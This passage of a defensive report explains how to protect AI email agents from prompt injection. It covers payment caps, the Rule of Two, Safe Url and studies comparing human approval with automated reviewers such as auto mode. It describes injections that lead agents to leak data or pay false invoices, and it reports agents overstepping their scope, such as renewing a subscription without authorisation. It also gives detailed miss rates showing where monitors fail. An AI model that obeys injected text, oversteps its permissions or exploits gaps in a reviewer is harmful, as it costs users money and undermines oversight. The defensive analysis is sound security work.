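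After new safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks on its Opus 4.5 model to 1.4%, Anthropic similarly wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

An agent with a 1% failure rate causes ten harmful cases per 1,000 messages, about four times the average human figure of 2.6. But if people take the harmful action 7.6% of the time, and half of those actions end in harm, staff would cause 38 cases per 1,000 and the agent would be a clear improvement. So a 99% success rate can be tolerable against ordinary mass phishing.

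Willison's standard makes more sense against an attacker who searches for a weakness. Someone attacking a website can try thousands of inputs, and a single success may expose the whole database. An email agent is in a similar position if attackers can test messages on their own copy and the agent can access everything its user can. The average miss rate of 1% is then irrelevant, because the attacker sends only messages that the filter misses.

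A model may never meet that standard. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent of parameterised queries. He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly with ordinary software that limits what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

One rule he quotes, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's content should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. The loss per case in the formula would fall to almost zero, so the agent would be tolerable even at an action rate of 35%. But it could no longer pay a genuine invoice that arrived by email.

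### Worse than a person, but worth using

An agent can cause more harm than a person and still be worth having. At Proofpoint's rough figure of 0.4 missed messages per user per year, an agent that fails 11% of the time would cause 0.044 harmful cases per user per year. At an average loss of $1,130 per case, these would cost about $50 a year. If the agent saves its user an hour a week, worth perhaps $2,400 a year, an employer could reasonably accept that loss. At the $123,000 average loss for business email compromise, the cost would be about $5,400 a year, and the agent would not be worth having.

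Nolan (2025) interviewed Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Eriksen doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users and wanted much clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. The models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between $50 and $5,400 comes entirely from the loss per case. An employer can narrow that gap today by letting the agent sort and draft email without access to the bank account. The employer should also count the losses of customers, who get none of the saved time.

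## Adding a check before consequential actions and testing it

An employer can prevent an email agent's most expensive mistake by denying it access to the bank account. But the agent often needs to be able to make payments or send email, and then something other than the agent has to decide whether each action goes ahead. That can be a fixed rule in the payment software, a second model, or a person who answers a confirmation prompt, a request to approve an action before the agent takes it.

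Checking the action can catch attacks that checking the incoming message misses. According to OpenAI, classifiers that screen incoming content usually miss fully developed prompt injections, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. But a $9,000 payment to an unfamiliar account stands out whatever the message said.

### Choosing which actions need a check

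The procedure starts with a list of everything the agent can do, including actions nobody intends it to take. An action is consequential if it has effects outside the conversation that are harmful or hard to undo. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, these include changes to production systems, movements of sensitive data and significant financial or external actions.

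The guide also uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system makes another decision. If the agent only drafts emails for its user to send, the worst outcome is a bad draft, but an agent that can also send them could disclose everything in the mailbox.

Each consequential action then gets at least one of five treatments:

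- Remove it: the agent has no means of taking the action.
- Cap it: ordinary software limits the amount, the recipients or the frequency.
- Delay it: the action waits for a fixed time, and a person can cancel it.
- Make it reversible: a deleted email, for example, goes to a folder that the agent can't empty.
- Require approval: a person or a separate system has to agree first.

Removal and caps work even when nobody is paying attention, but a delay helps only if somebody looks at what is waiting, and approval helps only if the reviewer recognises a harmful request.

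OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment limit belongs in the payment system. Writing "never pay more than $500" in the agent's instructions does not enforce the limit, because an attacker who misleads the model may also get it to ignore that instruction. OpenAI adds that a model's judgment should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that forbids an action still applies when the user has turned off permission prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation.

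### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI's distinction between sources and sinks helps identify the actions that need attention. An outsider's email is a source, and sending data to a third party is a sink. Either can be harmless alone, so the list should mark every sink the agent can use after reading outside content.

Web addresses are an easily overlooked sink. EchoLeak, for instance, sent private data out in the address of an image. OpenAI's defence is a check called Safe Url, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how it works:

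1. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations collects addresses from the public web, as a search engine does.
2. When the agent is about to load an address, the check looks for exactly that address in the crawler's collection.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a secret from this user's conversation.
4. If the address is missing, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

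OpenAI decided against simply allowing a list of well-known sites, partly because a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". Safe Url prompts users less often, but it protects only against leaks through the web address. The loaded page may still contain lies or injected instructions, and a false invoice can work without a web address.

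### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because B includes sensitive systems such as a bank account and C includes payments and deletions. An agent may also switch between pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

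Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot:

| Property given up | What Email-Bot may do | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Read email from trusted senders only | It ignores new customers |
| B | Work without real private data, as in a test environment | It can't manage a real inbox |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Some messages have to wait |

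mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*, a commentary on Meta's post, notes that the main difficulty for email is that untrusted spam and sensitive private messages arrive in the same inbox. An email agent can hardly give up A (processing untrusted input) or B (access to private data), so the property to restrict is usually C (changing state or communicating externally).

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, similarly argues that restricting the routes by which data can leave is by far the easiest way to prevent data theft without making the system much less useful. His example is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests. Injected text can still distort an answer in this mode. OpenAI's security chief says the setting is not meant for everyone because it reduces functionality.

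Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail. It may make an ordinary mistake or give its user false information. An agent that can't pay or send anything could still summarise a false invoice so convincingly that its user pays it.

### An assistant that drafts but doesn't send

Suppose a firm's email assistant handles supplier invoices. It may draft replies but not send them, and it may pay only known payees, up to $500 per payment and $2,000 per week. The firm's list looks like this:

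| Action | Worst result if someone misleads the assistant | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a reply | A false or indiscreet draft | None, since the user reads and sends it |
| Send or forward email | Disclosure of the whole mailbox | Removed |
| Load a web address | Disclosure of data in the address | Capped: public addresses only |
| Delete an email | A lost warning or deadline | Reversible for 30 days |
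| Pay a known payee within the limits | $2,000 lost in a week | Capped, and delayed by one working day |
| Pay a known payee above the limits | A large loss | Approval by a person |
| Add a payee or change bank details | Later payments go to a criminal | Removed: an employee does it after calling a number already on file |

The payment software keeps the list of payees and adds up the weekly total. It also sends the owner a daily list of waiting payments, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the assistant's account of them.

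Limits on payees and amounts don't ensure that a payment belongs to the task. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The firm can guard against this by having the payment software require a matching purchase order.

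The assistant still has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads strangers' email, has access to private data and pays invoices. The payee list, the limits and the purchase order serve as the validation Meta requires. They restrict how the assistant uses the payment tool without taking the tool away.

The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more general design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program. As the program runs, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from. A rule could then forbid any payment to an account number that came from an email.

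The value of the limits is easiest to see in money. Suppose 200 messages a year get past the filter and ask for a payment, and the agent goes along with 1% of them. That makes two wrongful payments a year. At the average business email compromise loss of $123,000, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Protection | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 × $123,000 | $246,000 |
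| A person who catches 13.6% | 2 × 86.4% × $123,000 | About $212,500 |
| An automated check that catches 89% | 2 × 11% × $123,000 | About $27,100 |
| The assistant's payment limits | 2 × $2,000 | At most $4,000 |

The two detection rates come from a test of coding commands, so they may not carry over to invoices. The last row assumes that someone notices each fraud within a week. Even with a wide margin of error in both assumptions, the limits protect the firm better than a typical reviewer would.

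The limits also reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. If the firm pays 60 invoices a month and 12 exceed the limits, the person has to consider 12 requests instead of 60.

### Do people catch a dangerous request?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the user to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it worries that people will click through the prompts, creating an illusion of oversight. The usual explanation for clicking through is approval fatigue, where people who have seen many prompts start approving them without reading them.

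Users of two coding tools approve nearly all permission prompts, but this doesn't show that they approve without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's coding tool. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will also approve 97. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate because software doesn't get tired. To tell careful approval from careless approval, someone has to plant a request that the reviewer should refuse.

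Anthropic did this in a study published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same commands.

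The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking a person about everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch.

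The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start. Shorter sessions alone would not fix the problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

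Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may just want the work done differently, but they show that people read a proposal when it contains a real choice. This is a reason for an email agent to ask about the week's payments together, with new or unusual ones listed first.

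Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with every tool trusted. Those sessions skip the prompts that would have caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The study has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be with the firm's money. The commands concerned software, and no comparable study covers invoices or outgoing email. Anthropic was evaluating its own product just before making it the default. Willison finds it entirely believable that auto mode works better than constant approval by people, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

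Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

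### Why an agent's request differs from a phishing email

People are likely to do worse when a harmful request comes from their own agent than when it arrives in a phishing email.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 303 participants. Each completed three of nine realistic tasks using an agent that the researchers had compromised. In the email task, participants asked the agent to review and answer messages, and the agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual and, if so, what.

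| Warning shown | Noticed something unusual, all tasks | Noticed something unusual, email task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | Not given |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 15% |

Only 2.7% of participants who saw just the disclaimer correctly identified the attack. The interrupting alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. Even with this alert, three quarters of the answers mentioned nothing unusual.

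Li and colleagues attribute the difference from phishing to the person's goal. Someone who receives an unexpected email wants to know whether it is safe, whereas someone who has given an agent a task wants to know whether it is done. The user also relies on the agent's description of the request. A prompt that reads "Pay invoice 4471 from your usual supplier" leaves out the odd email address that might reveal the fraud. The user asked for the invoices to be paid, expects such a prompt and has approved many like it.

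Alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. For email, where checking takes more effort, the share rose by less than six percentage points. Some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more.

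These percentages are inexact. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but 85 of the 303 participants noticed something at least once, so it is more likely a share of tasks. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes for the three warnings. The study measured whether participants noticed deception, but they were not asked to approve the harmful action itself, so it doesn't show whether they would have refused a payment.

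An approval prompt should include facts that don't come from the agent. OpenAI's guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For a payment, the payment software can supply the account number, the amount and the date of the last payment to that account. The user can check a fact such as "First payment to this account" in seconds.

### A second model in place of the person

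Companies increasingly give the approval decision to another model. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in late October it began extending that default to most Claude apps. Users of Claude's browser extension can still choose to approve each action themselves or skip all approvals. Kiro's new review approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

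Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode's two layers in more detail. One layer scans incoming content and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection. The other examines each proposed action that isn't on a list of routine exceptions. A fast filter decides first and errs towards blocking, then a slower review with step-by-step reasoning reconsiders whatever the filter flags. If the review blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

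The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside content. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to a bad decision. In this respect, the check is more independent than a person who relies on the agent's summary.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews actions that would reach outside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so a person had to decide three times instead of 720.

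How many dangerous actions such checks miss depends heavily on the test:

| Check and test | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- |
| Auto mode, commands planted in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | 17% |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
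| Codex's reviewer, synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Codex's reviewer, three kinds of synthetic prompt injection | 0.7% |
| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

The 17% miss rate comes from real behaviour, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The 7% miss rate was 12% before a round of improvement with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the gain did not come only from learning particular examples.

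The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test from April, before Anthropic's later improvements. It used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The paper attributes the 81% to this different workload and does not see it as contradicting Anthropic's figures. The result still matters for email, where an instruction such as "deal with the invoices" leaves the scope just as unclear.

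Good results on synthetic attacks may not carry over to attacks that have already misled an agent. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, Codex's reviewer stopped only 69% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas a miss rate of 0.7% would suggest about 99%. The two tests used different attacks and model versions, and some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer.

### What remains of the human step

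With automated approval, a new condition replaces the human step: a missed message does harm only if it misleads the agent and the resulting action either bypasses the check or passes it. In the formula, the chance of a harmful action becomes

**a × (1 − r × d)**

where a is the chance that the agent attempts the harmful action, r is the share of such attempts that reach the check, and d is the share of those that the check blocks. With d at 89%, the result depends strongly on r:

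| Agent attempts the harmful action | Every attempt reaches the check | 63% of attempts reach the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.44% |
| 11% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

In the test by Ji and colleagues, 63% of state-changing actions reached auto mode's reviewing model. With that coverage and the low human estimate, the break-even rate was about 0.26%. An agent that attempts harmful actions at a 1% rate is therefore safer than the staff if the check covers every state-changing action, but not if it covers only 63% of them.

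An automated check also lacks some things an employee may know, such as that the firm never ordered the goods or that the supplier's real bookkeeper retired last year. A model that compares each action with the user's instructions is unlikely to flag a false invoice if the user said "pay the invoices that are due." Anthropic's published figures for auto mode cover only Claude Code, so outsiders can't say how often the check catches such a payment in Anthropic's other apps.

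Copies of the same check can also fail together, as identical agents can. Buying an agent from another company doesn't guarantee a different check. Kiro's review, for example, currently runs on an Anthropic model.

A few decisions are still worth referring to a person. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems instead of relying on auto mode. A firm could reasonably treat a first payment to a new supplier the same way. If the software handles routine requests, the person sees far fewer prompts, and those that remain are more likely to matter. People may read these prompts more carefully, but none of these studies tested that.

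### Testing the check

A test needs planted harmful requests, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. Each request should fit the work in progress, as a changed bank account would among real invoices, and the reviewer should have enough information to recognise the problem. Some requests should come from an agent misled by injected instructions, and others from an agent misled by plain deception. Approving a planted request must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's study.

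If the organisation uses both a person and an automated check, it should give them the same requests and record where they disagree, because a second reviewer is worth adding only if it catches what the first one misses. If the check blocks 89 of 100 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for its block rate is about 81% to 94%.

Long sessions need their own test, because a reviewer who does well on the third prompt may do badly on the sixtieth. The organisation should choose the position of each planted request at random, which rules out the possibility that only quick clickers reach the late ones. It would need about 105 planted requests early in sessions and another 105 late in them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%. It should spread these over many people, since anyone who has just caught one will watch for more.

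False alarms decide whether people keep the check switched on. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 consequential requests, two of which are harmful, and the check blocks 89% of harmful requests. It will stop 1.8 harmful requests on average, along with this many harmless ones:

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmless requests stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | Auto mode on Anthropic's internal traffic | 4 |
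| 8.5% | Auto mode's fast filter alone, on the same traffic | 85 |
| 31.9% | Auto mode on the ambiguous tasks | 318 |

Four false alarms are a minor burden, especially if the agent can find another approach by itself. If a person had to review 318 false alarms, approval fatigue would return. The organisation should therefore run the check on a month of its own legitimate requests before relying on it.

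The share of harmful actions that never reach the check is the number most likely to go unmeasured. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode caught 29.7% of the dangerous actions it examined but only 19.0% of all dangerous actions. This means about 64% of the dangerous actions reached it (19.0 / 29.7), so even a perfect reviewer would have missed about 36%. Skipping the review can be reasonable if something else contains the damage, as Codex's sandbox is meant to do, but an email agent works directly in the real mailbox with no comparable containment.

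To measure this share, testers should first identify which payments left the test account and which messages went out after each simulated attack, then search the logs to see whether the check examined each one. Counting rejections can mislead because a rejection could come after the damage. One of OpenAI's tests, for example, counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it.

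The test result can also go out of date even if the check stays the same. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to change or send things. Any new action should stay blocked until someone has added it to the list, chosen a treatment for it and tested that treatment.
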